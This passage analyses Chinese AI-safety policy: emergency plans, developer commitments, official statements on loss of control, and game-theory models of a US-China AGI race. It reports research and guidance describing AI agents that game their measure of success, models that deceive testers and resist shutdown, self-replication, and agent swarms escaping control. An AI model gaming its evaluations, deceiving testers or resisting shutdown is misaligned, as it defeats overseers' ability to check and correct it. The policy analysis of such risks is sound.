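China has also begun to treat AI as a possible source of national emergencies. In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a National Emergency Response Plan that put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems. In September 2025 TC260 issued non-binding guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

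The guidelines divide an emergency into the four phases that Chinese officials already use for natural disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Providers should monitor their services continuously, respond quickly to incidents and review their own performance afterwards. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

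Zhang and colleagues find that the first two phases are underdeveloped for catastrophic risks. They propose filling the gap with frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance what it will do once a model reaches a given dangerous ability. For example, a developer might commit to testing every new model for self-replication and to keeping any model that passes a certain level off the internet until its engineers have better safeguards. The developer makes this commitment before it has spent heavily on the model and has a launch date to meet.

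The Chinese rules they review lack the main parts of such a policy.

- **Capability thresholds.** No rule names a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must do something more. The study takes the numerical pass marks in the chatbot standard as a sign that regulators would be willing to set such levels, which seems generous, since those marks measure how reliably a model refuses questions and not what it can do.
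- **Incident reporting.** Providers already have to report some incidents. What the study recommends is a dedicated channel between frontier developers and the authorities, which could carry news of a dangerous ability found in a laboratory before anyone is hurt. California, by comparison, requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Power to halt.** The study proposes suspending both public and internal access to critically dangerous models. None of the Chinese rules it describes would let a regulator stop a training run because of what the model had learned to do.

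The researchers suggest making safety policies and dangerous-capability tests part of the existing registry, so that a model could not be released to the public without them. This would not cover training or internal use. They also admit that companies might underreport problems, and that a policy can cover only the dangers its writers thought of.

Even a good domestic reporting system might not help other countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she takes China's handling of Covid-19 as a sign that the country would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

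### What Chinese developers have promised

Some developers have accepted on paper the kind of limits that the rules leave out. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in agreeing to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three Chinese companies has done so. Five of the other 17 signatories also broke this promise, so the failure isn't unique to Chinese companies.

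In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by having people deliberately attack them. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The commitments set no threshold at which a company would have to stop.

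Outsiders can't easily tell how seriously companies take any of this. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks, but didn't publish the results. A Concordia survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Some of the others may be testing in private, but companies in a hurry feel little pressure to keep promises that nobody can check.

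The most detailed Chinese proposal is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia. It sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work continues. One that crosses a red line may face restrictions on release or further development. The framework is the closest thing China has to a written plan for stopping development, but it is voluntary for developers.

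A follow-up paper, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes tests of agents whose behaviour drifts as they gain experience. Some learned to game the measure of success instead of doing the task, and some reused unsafe tools. Reminding them about safety, or writing restrictions into their instructions, gave only superficial protection. A developer that relied mainly on such instructions to meet the May opinions would therefore be badly prepared.

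Private thresholds can at least provide warning. In August 2026, Concordia reported through AI Safety in China that its indices of frontier risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia set that threshold itself, so crossing it did not legally require developers to act.

### An early stage, or words that cost nothing?

On a hopeful reading, these documents are the start of real limits on what AI can do. Chinese regulators often test an idea in guidance before making it compulsory, and they have moved quickly on agents. TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, three agencies turned it into duties for agent developers in May 2026, and a mandatory standard was in preparation by that September. Schaefer also thinks people who call Beijing dismissive miss how much AI regulation it is already planning.

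A sceptic would answer that officials have described the danger without giving anything up to avoid it. The 2024 warning about self-replication led to no compulsory test. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That judgement predates the incidents of 2026 and may have changed since. The third edition also had a diplomatic use. It appeared shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and a day later a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited it when asked about American warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

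The hopeful reading is probably right about rules on how agents behave, and the sceptical reading is probably right about limits on how capable models may become. China is likely to make some controls on agents compulsory, partly because they suit its economic plans. A factory will buy more agents if it trusts it can stop them. A strict agent standard could still delay some products, but the state could adopt one without asking any laboratory to train a weaker model. No published draft would require laboratories to train weaker models.

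China's leadership would give strong evidence that it accepts such rules if it legally required companies to test models for abilities such as self-replication during development, and to stop at a set level until a regulator agreed that work could continue. The requirement would have to cover models that companies do not release. The level would also have to be one that Chinese laboratories might soon reach, since a limit far beyond their abilities would not restrict them. Officials could take the wording from the draft export ban of October 2026, which already describes systems with such abilities.

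## What leaders, Party organs and scientists say

Regulators are unlikely to order a Chinese lab to stop training a model without the leadership's approval, so what leaders say matters. Xi has talked about the dangers of AI since at least 2018, and official language has become more alarming since 2024.

### How to read an official statement

How much a statement counts depends most on the speaker's rank. The Central Committee, a body of several hundred senior officials, adopts decisions that Party members must carry out, and Xi's own instructions carry at least as much weight in practice. Ministers speak mainly for their ministries, and professors speak for themselves even when they advise the state.

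An article's significance also depends on the outlet. *People's Daily* is the Central Committee's newspaper, and *Qiushi* is its theory journal. *Global Times*, a tabloid published by *People's Daily*, has more freedom, so its stories show what the authorities will tolerate more than what they have decided. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates a September 2026 *Global Times* report that three researchers at Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Chinese readers could therefore read about human extinction, but as something that worried Americans.

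Leaders also say different things to different audiences. They may use a speech to win over foreign guests, but they use texts for Party officials to give instructions, so the internal texts are usually better evidence of what the leadership wants.

Finally, it helps to check whether lower bodies repeat Xi's phrases. Officials quote him to show loyalty and give their own plans some authority, so they prefer phrases they expect to last. In June 2026, a People's Daily column on AI and national security quoted his call to assess and prevent AI's potential risks, which comes from the same 2018 instruction in which he asked for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Eight years of repetition show that officials can safely use the phrase, but not that anyone has done much to address those risks.

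### From the 2024 reform decision to the Shanghai speech

In July 2024 the Central Committee's third plenum adopted a long decision on reform. The decision listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters and, for the first time, called for monitoring AI safety. The Economist, in a 2024 report carried by Mint, interpreted this as Xi's clearest signal yet that he took warnings of AI catastrophe seriously.

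*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the Economist's reading is less certain than it sounds. But the list supports that reading, because it puts AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters, which kill people, whereas the Party usually treats forbidden speech as a separate problem.

The decision also seems to have influenced the national emergency plan issued seven months later, which grouped AI with other disasters in much the same way. As a result, officials had to watch for accidents and respond to them, but nobody was required to build a weaker model.

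A study guide for Party officials, which Xi reportedly edited himself, went further. It told them to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". It also said that AI would determine the fate of all mankind and so must always be controllable, and that regulators should act before problems appear. This is probably the most encouraging text of the period for the view that China's leaders would accept rules to avoid losing control of AI, because its readers were the officials who would have to carry it out. However, its call for early action conflicts with the trigger-based regulation that China has often practised since.

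In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures the country's top officials and Xi then tells them what to conclude. This time he asked for progress in AI research, industry and applications, and for better systems to regulate AI. He said China should "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing it, by which he probably meant staying ahead of rivals more than keeping control of machines. He also called for early warning and emergency response systems.

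Xi gave his best-known speech on the subject in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how people should live with machines that have begun to think, and how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. He also said that AI should "always remain under human control". That phrase is harder to read as an instruction to censor content than the 2018 wording, though it leaves open which humans should be in control.

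In the same speech Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). This was a familiar complaint about American technology controls. Xi was seeking a concession from Washington, whereas he asked nothing definite of anyone when he spoke about human control. If Washington loosened its controls, Chinese laboratories would have more advanced chips and could train more powerful models. The headline in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, was about jointly building a fair global system of AI governance. Xi has also proposed open-source AI to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to another Caixin headline, even though nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

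Other parts of the state soon echoed the speech. In October the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson used almost the same words about human control to explain the draft export rules. In November a column in People's Daily opened with Xi's questions about thinking machines, but it was about protecting the public from cyber threats, a more ordinary problem than the one he had raised.

TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi's Shanghai speech. His speechwriters may have taken the idea from the regulators, in which case the speech mainly gave political backing to work already under way.

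### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published its warning about an "intelligence explosion", which usually refers to AI improving itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human abilities. According to jacquesthibs, the journal warned that in such an event AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

Some Chinese readers interpret the journal's term, *zhineng baofa*, loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean only that AI is advancing quickly. Whether the term means "burst" or "explosion", the warning describes a machine with its own goals that threatens human survival, which is a clear case of loss of control. The warning is not about forbidden speech or hostile foreigners, the usual concerns of political control.

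Matt Sheehan calls the *Qiushi* article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. His judgement is about official language and doesn't imply that policy has changed too. Others may read the article as the journal's own view. It didn't call for slower development. *Qiushi* also publishes Xi's speeches, and the same words would have carried much more weight under his name.

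Some state media kept the same tone afterwards. In late November, the New York Times published an opinion article predicting that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* called the article closer to fiction than analysis and attributed China's rapid progress to careful policy guidance and support for innovation. Its writers evidently felt no need to sound alarmed, though a tabloid editorial doesn't decide policy.

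The timing is also somewhat suspicious. The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the two agreed there that humans must always be involved in military decisions. A warning in the Party's journal would have helped Xi appear serious about AI risk. Or the editors may simply have chosen a topic that was about to be in the news.

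The article suggests that the Party is now more willing to discuss whether AI threatens human survival, but it does not yet seem to have changed what it requires. Ministry officials who raise this threat can now cite the Party's own journal, where before they risked sounding like an executive at an American AI lab.

### The security minister's six dangers

Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026, published in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, is much less hopeful. Bloomberg, in Business Standard, called it one of the clearest explanations so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. The table lists his six dangers in order, following the Chinese text on JRJ, a financial news site.

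| Order | Danger | Where Chen thinks it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security: cheap, mass-produced rumours, deepfakes and fake accounts | "Hostile forces" and others with bad intentions |
| 2 | Cyberattacks that AI plans and carries out automatically | Some countries and organisations; he names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 3 | Spying and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, and careless users of foreign AI and open-source agents |
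| 4 | Unequal technological development | Countries that use export controls and closed systems to keep others behind |
| 5 | Strain on the way the state governs society | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions and outdated laws |
| 6 | A new kind of warfare | Armies that use AI to find and strike targets; he cites the American and Israeli conflict with Iran |

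Chen does not include AI escaping human control among his six dangers. The first is that AI doing exactly what its users ask could threaten the Party's rule and social stability. The fifth comes closest because it is about decisions that nobody can explain or answer for, but people may still be able to turn off a system they can't explain.

Chen's discussion of the open-source agent OpenClaw shows the difference. China's computer emergency team had warned about the agent's own mistakes, a small loss of control. Chen worries instead that an outsider could remotely take over the agent's permissions on a device, or that the agent could leak private information.

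The essay clearly puts political control ahead of any other meaning of control, and it is the best direct evidence of the security services' priorities on this question. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks it shows that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries and not as a humanitarian question (Dima 2026, *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees it as part of a broader view that China must move faster to use AI to find vulnerabilities and defend itself. If Chan is right, the security services' fear of AI gives them a reason to support building more of it.

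Chen's remedies also suggest that the minister does not want to limit the most capable models. The first is the Party's overall leadership, according to Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper. He also asks for a supervision platform, regular guidance on risks, more work on chips, shared stores of data, and a national network of computing centres. The chips and computing centres would provide more of the hardware that trains those models.

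One of Chen's proposals could help prevent loss of control, though. He wants faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as its use and supervision, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Interim Measures exempt research, so such a law could reach models that companies never release. Chen doesn't explain what the law should require, so it might mandate tests for self-replication or only punish engineers who leak secrets.

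Xi has evidently said enough about AI for a minister such as Chen to quote him in support of almost any policy. Chen's essay opens with eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI before it turns to the dangers. The first, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, is that China must treat AI as a strategic industry. The second includes the principle that innovation is the main driving force and security the baseline.

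Chen may not speak for the whole government. His essay in the regulator's magazine listed AI dangers but left out loss of control. One day later, TC260, the regulator's own standards committee, published the third edition of the Safety Governance Framework, which describes that danger in detail and gives examples of models that resisted shutdown. Different parts of the state worry about different things, and the security services have much more power than a standards committee.

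### The scientists on each side

Xi heard early on, from people he had reason to listen to, that humans could lose control to AI. The Economist reported that Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, warned him about AI's catastrophic risks in Beijing in July 2023. The magazine also described a group of elite Chinese scientists with similar fears.

- **Andrew Yao**, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in July 2024 that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.
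- **Xue Lan** chaired the state's expert committee on AI governance and thought AI might threaten the human race.
- **Zhang Ya-Qin**, a former president of Baidu, shared that view.
- **Zeng Yi** of the Chinese Academy of Sciences believed that AGI would eventually see people as people see ants.

Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his AI research. The letter doesn't show that Xi shares Yao's views about extinction, though people who hope for Chinese restraint often treat it as a sign of his sympathy. Xi could admire a famous scientist who stayed to build up Chinese computer science without agreeing with him about that risk.

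Advocates of AI development also had access to the leadership. Zhu Songchun, who advised the Party and directed a state-backed programme to develop AGI, argued that AI was as important as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The comparison is awkward for the argument that China would accept rules because AI is dangerous. China built those weapons at enormous cost because they were dangerous and its rivals had them. Yin Hejun, the science minister, used an old Party slogan to argue that development was China's greatest source of security.

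According to the Economist, most of China's security officials also saw falling behind America as the bigger risk. The industry ministry, MIIT, was more cautious than its job might suggest, and told researchers to test models for threats to humans. Such disagreements had pushed the national AI law off the government's agenda. That July, the official responsible for drafting the law warned against putting either safety or speed first.

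In March 2024 an international panel of scientists meeting in Beijing asked researchers to shut down models that seek power, copy themselves or deceive people. More than two years later, China's official guidance describes all of these behaviours, but no binding rule requires a company to shut down a model that shows them.

Some of The Economist's other expectations have proved more accurate than others. It thought the 2024 decision might bring new restrictions on AI research, but two years later the exemption for research remained and the national law had not appeared. Sheehan expected China to create an AI safety institute. China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose powers are unclear.

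Chinese companies have also become much more ambitious. In 2024 the Economist found that more of them were at least saying they took AI's risks seriously. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. The companies are openly pursuing the kind of self-improvement that could lead to the explosion *Qiushi* warned about, and the leadership hasn't publicly told them to stop.

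### How much the statements are worth

A speech reveals less about what the leadership believes than an act that requires sacrifice. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially sees a 30 percent chance that the leadership seriously fears losing control to AI.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the leadership is afraid | Chance if it isn't | Observer's new estimate |
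|---|---|---|---|
| A speech to foreign guests about human control | 90% | 75% | 34% |
| The same message in a guide for Party officials | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| An order to halt a valuable Chinese model | 40% | 2% | 90% |

The Shanghai speech barely changes the estimate, while the guide for officials changes it more. An order to halt a valuable model would nearly settle the question, although even a frightened leadership might well not give one. Other numbers would be reasonable, but only strange ones would make the speech more informative than such an order.

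Sceptics say that warning about AI commits China's leaders to little while China is behind, but this may not be true for much longer. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chinese leaders may therefore soon have to decide how to handle a Chinese model with the dangers they have warned about. If they let a company release it widely after a routine content check, their speeches will look like diplomacy. The case that they meant what they said will be much stronger if they delay the release until testers have looked for deception and self-replication.

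Diplomacy can't explain all of these statements, because the study guide was for Chinese officials and the 2024 decision dealt mostly with domestic reform. But Xi gave the Shanghai speech at an international conference, and public warnings make China look responsible to countries that might otherwise let the United States write the rules.

Even insincere statements can have effects later, because officials can treat them as permission to act. If someone at the CAC wanted to add a test for self-replication to the model registry, an economic planner might object that it would slow companies down. The regulator could quote Xi on human control, and few officials would want to argue openly with that. The test could then delay Chinese companies by months.

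The planner can also quote Xi, on innovation as the main driving force or on seizing the initiative. Since both can cite him, the outcome would depend on which of them had more power and on recent events. A serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would strengthen the regulator's case, while an American breakthrough would strengthen the planner's.

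## How competition with the United States changes the incentive

An American breakthrough would help China's growth planners. In the one-country example, a leadership that saw less than a two-thirds chance of keeping control did best not to build AGI. But with a rival, China's holding back no longer guarantees that nobody builds it.

### The example with a second country

The numbers are again illustrative. China and the United States each decide whether to build AGI, and *p* is the chance that the builder keeps control of it. If both refrain, each keeps what it has, worth 1. A country that builds alone expects 1.5 × *p*, as before. The other country expects only 0.3 × *p*, because it faces a far stronger rival if the builder keeps control and loses everything if the builder doesn't. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, so each expects the average of those two amounts, 0.9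 × *p*.

| China | United States | What China expects | If *p* is 0.8 | If *p* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Builds | Refrains | 1.5 × *p* | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Refrains | Builds | 0.3 × *p* | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Builds | Builds | 0.9 × *p* | 0.72 | 0.45 |

At 0.8, China does better by building, whether or not the United States builds. It gets 1.20 instead of 1 if the United States refrains, and 0.72 instead of 0.24 if the United States builds. The United States faces the same payoffs, so the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and each gets 0.72, though each would get 1 if both refrained.

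At 0.5, China's best choice depends on what the United States does. If the United States refrains from building, China should refrain too (a payoff of 1 against 0.75), and if the United States builds, China should build (0.45 against 0.15). This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

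The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when *p* falls below two thirds, the same threshold as in the one-country example. Below that threshold, the leadership in the one-country example stopped, but a leadership competing with the United States should stop only if it is confident enough that the Americans will stop too.

| China's estimate of *p* | China should refrain only if the chance of American restraint is above |
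|---|---|
| 70% | No chance is high enough |
| 60% | 78% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 7% |

A leadership that fears losing control therefore needs less reassurance, but it still needs some. One as pessimistic as Tegmark would need very little.

Companies in a hurry skip tests, so it is unrealistic to assume, as the example has so far, that racing doesn't affect *p*. Suppose a lone builder would have a 50 percent chance of keeping control and two racers only 30 percent. If the Americans are already building, China's expected value is 0.27 if it joins them and 0.15 if it stands aside, so it still joins. Standing aside becomes the better choice only if joining cuts *p* to below a third of its former level, here below 17 percent.

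### What the published models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, get a similar result from a model in which one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The countries choose only between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, so the model fits pacing better than it fits a ban. The first to finish gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either of them accelerated. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first anyway. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays when

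(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the left side is 2. A shared loss of 1 then leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a loss of 3 makes mutual caution stable. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore want each side to be able to verify what the other is doing.

In a version of the game with many rounds, caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, provided that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI is still distant, but leaders also see the least reason to sign one then.

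An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, includes a formula for how likely catastrophe must be before mutual restraint becomes stable. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from catastrophe, the threshold is *W* / (*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10 percent for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent for someone who thinks the two are equal in size.

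The essay adds that fear of coming second never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. That holds in the two-country example too, but the fear increases how much reassurance a country needs. If coming second were as bad as winning is good, a China that put *p* at 50 percent would have to be 75 percent sure of American restraint instead of 55 percent. The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers a treaty fanciful. In his view, governments that take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that being months behind could mean being behind forever.

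Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model that compares the country that deploys AGI first with the one that comes second. Suppose the winner takes everything, and let *q* be the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* its value, *D* the damage from a catastrophe and *I* the investment.

- First: *q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *D* − *I*
- Second: −(1 − *q*) × *D*

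A catastrophe harms both countries equally, so that harm cancels out when a country compares the two lines. If *q* is 0.5 and *I* is 10, going first beats coming second once *V* exceeds 20, however bad the catastrophe is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds 120 when *D* is 100, or 220 when *D* is 200. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries deploy there even though they expect to lose. The range widens as the catastrophe gets worse. A Lowy Institute article applies the idea to Washington and Beijing, and assumes that both already understand how unsafe the technology is. That is doubtful for Beijing, given how its security minister ranks the dangers.

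Tan assumes that the race is already under way, so the model leaves out the case in which both countries wait. The two-country example gives the same result once the rival is building. If loss of control scores −1 instead of 0, the gain from joining the race is still 0.6 × *p*. But when *p* is 50 percent, the confidence that China needs in American restraint falls from 55 to 29 percent. Greater fear of losing control therefore doesn't restrain a country that is sure its rival will build, but it makes restraint considerably easier for a country that isn't sure. Which model fits China depends largely on what Beijing expects the United States to do.

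Fear of losing control to AI can even lead a country to develop it faster. Tan calculates that a country which trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra incentive to build AGI first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference in their chances of building it safely. A Chinese official who concluded from the Hugging Face attack that American laboratories were careless might therefore want China to speed up. Tan finds the same reasoning among American executives, including Amodei.

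Tan's two remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the prize. In the two-country example with *p* at 0.8, suppose a lone builder had to share the prize so that it got 1.2 × *p* and its rival got 0.6 × *p*. Building alone would then be worth 0.96, less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. A follow-up paper, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), proposes a voluntary scheme that would take money from the race and spend it on making AI safe sooner. However, both countries would have to trust the winner to pay after it had become far stronger than everyone else.

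### How China has behaved

Beijing has mostly acted as if it expects the Americans to build advanced AI. The clearest case is its response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model's release alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). Zhipu claimed in August 2026 that it had done so.

The drive to put AI into every industry is weaker evidence. The State Council's target of having agents and smart devices across most of the economy by 2027 is more about using AI than advancing its frontier, and a government could use Tegmark's controllable tools in its factories while banning AGI. But the drive still makes restraint harder over time, because a ministry that has promised more productive factories will want better models every year, and companies that have reorganised around AI will complain if those models arrive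 more slowly.

Zhipu's plans combine racing with caution. In July its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend two years on the "Touch High Project", an effort to build AI systems that improve themselves. According to Mint, he also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions. That is a large sum for a company of Zhipu's size, and it is unclear how much of it the company will spend.

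In the example, a company that fears losing control but won't stop would be expected to spend on safety in this way. Such spending can also weaken the incentive for restraint. If research raised *p* from 50 to 80 percent, mutual racing would be less dangerous, and worth 0.72 to each country instead of 0.45. But each country would then gain more from building alone than from mutual restraint, which would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

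China's tolerance of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, is harder to reconcile with fear of losing control. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights, and even the October draft on exports would license open-source models automatically. American companies can study these models too. The commercial benefit is fairly clear, since a company short of chips can win users around the world without running the model for them. If China's leaders thought current models might escape control, they would probably not accept that risk for commercial gain, so the policy suggests that they consider the models safe enough.

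A leadership that feared losing control to AI could still race if it expected the United States to race, as in a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. China's willingness to take precautions that hardly slow it down is a better test of that fear. Compulsory tests for self-replication would delay a laboratory by a few weeks at most, and would help China even if the United States did nothing. The lack of such tests is therefore stronger evidence than the race to match Mythos against the argument that China would accept rules to avoid losing control.

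### Why being behind matters

80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, notes that China is nowhere close to catching up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a figure that makes the gap look tiny, with the performance difference between US and Chinese models shrinking from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure is old, and it doesn't measure how many months behind the weaker models are. Two models can score almost equally on a test that is easy for both, even when the weaker one is half a year behind on harder work.

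The lag makes the danger look smaller from China. Some engineers at its top laboratories told the Journal that an existential threat seemed distant because the technology was still so immature. Qian told the newspaper that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things, and that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of studying AI's effects on society. If China stays half a year behind, its leaders will keep learning about each new danger from foreigners they distrust. When Anthropic warns about something it found in its own tests, a Chinese official also learns that Anthropic has something worth copying.

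Being behind also makes stopping less attractive to China, because a freeze would leave it in second place. Suppose this lowers the value of mutual restraint to China from 1 to 0.8. If *p* is 50 percent, China then needs to be 86 percent sure that the United States will refrain before it does so itself, up from 55 percent. If China put *p* between 53 and 67 percent, it would also break an agreement that it would otherwise have kept.

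### One proposal, two readings

The most prominent American plan for slowing down is Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, as it helped to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents could do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

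He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

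Under the plan, China limits how much the Americans can slow down. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Party will pull ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports protecting that lead with restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, stronger safeguards against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

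China replied within days. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the Cold War phrase to Xi, but the Journal attributes it to the spokesman, whose words commit the leadership to much less than Xi's would. Alberto also quotes *Global Times*, which alleged an attempt to curb China's AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global governance.

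The table shows how each part of the plan can look to the two sides. The right-hand column is partly inferred from these replies and from Beijing's older complaints about technology controls.

| Part of the plan | As a safety measure | As containment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down by no more than the lead | Buys time without letting an autocracy get ahead | The Americans slow down only as long as China stays second |
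| Chip controls | A bigger lead allows a longer slowdown | A rival asks for caution while it cuts off supplies |
| Limits on distillation | Stops others from copying models without the safety work | Closes a cheap way to catch up |
| Standards agreed among democracies | Starts with countries that trust each other | China gets rules that others have already written |
| Evaluators inside companies | Makes promises checkable | Could one day put foreigners in Chinese laboratories |

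Both readings are largely accurate. Amodei plainly fears that people will lose control of AI and wants China to stay behind. He answers the charge of containment by arguing that a country with no lead can't slow down at all without falling behind. But even a government that shared his fear would have little reason to welcome a plan that kept it permanently behind.

Treating calls for a slowdown as containment also suits Beijing, because officials can reject them without discussing whether the danger is real. On the day the ministry complained of fearmongering, TC260 published its own warning about models that deceive testers and resist shutdown. So the ministry's reply is better evidence of China's view of American motives than of its view of the risk. Terms on which China would slow down, such as an end to the chip controls, would have revealed much more, but the ministry didn't name any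 in the Journal's account.

Amodei kept the same conditions in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his third step is to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also proposes American legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed such a law, Beijing would have better evidence of American restraint than any essay, because American companies would be giving up speed they wanted.

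### "But China"

American opponents of AI regulation cite competition with China much as Chinese officials cite competition with America. After Amodei's essay, Trump posted that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. Abiri collects earlier examples. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

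Qian calls arguments like this "but China". On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States would feel comfortable with pacing once it was further ahead. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In her view, Americans keep finding new reasons to feel that China is catching up, mostly by mistaking its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful abilities.

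- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of China's consumption, and power can't replace missing chips.
- **Talent.** A few famous researchers have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
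- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and platforms such as WeChat keep their data to themselves, so laboratories in both countries learn mostly from the same Western internet.

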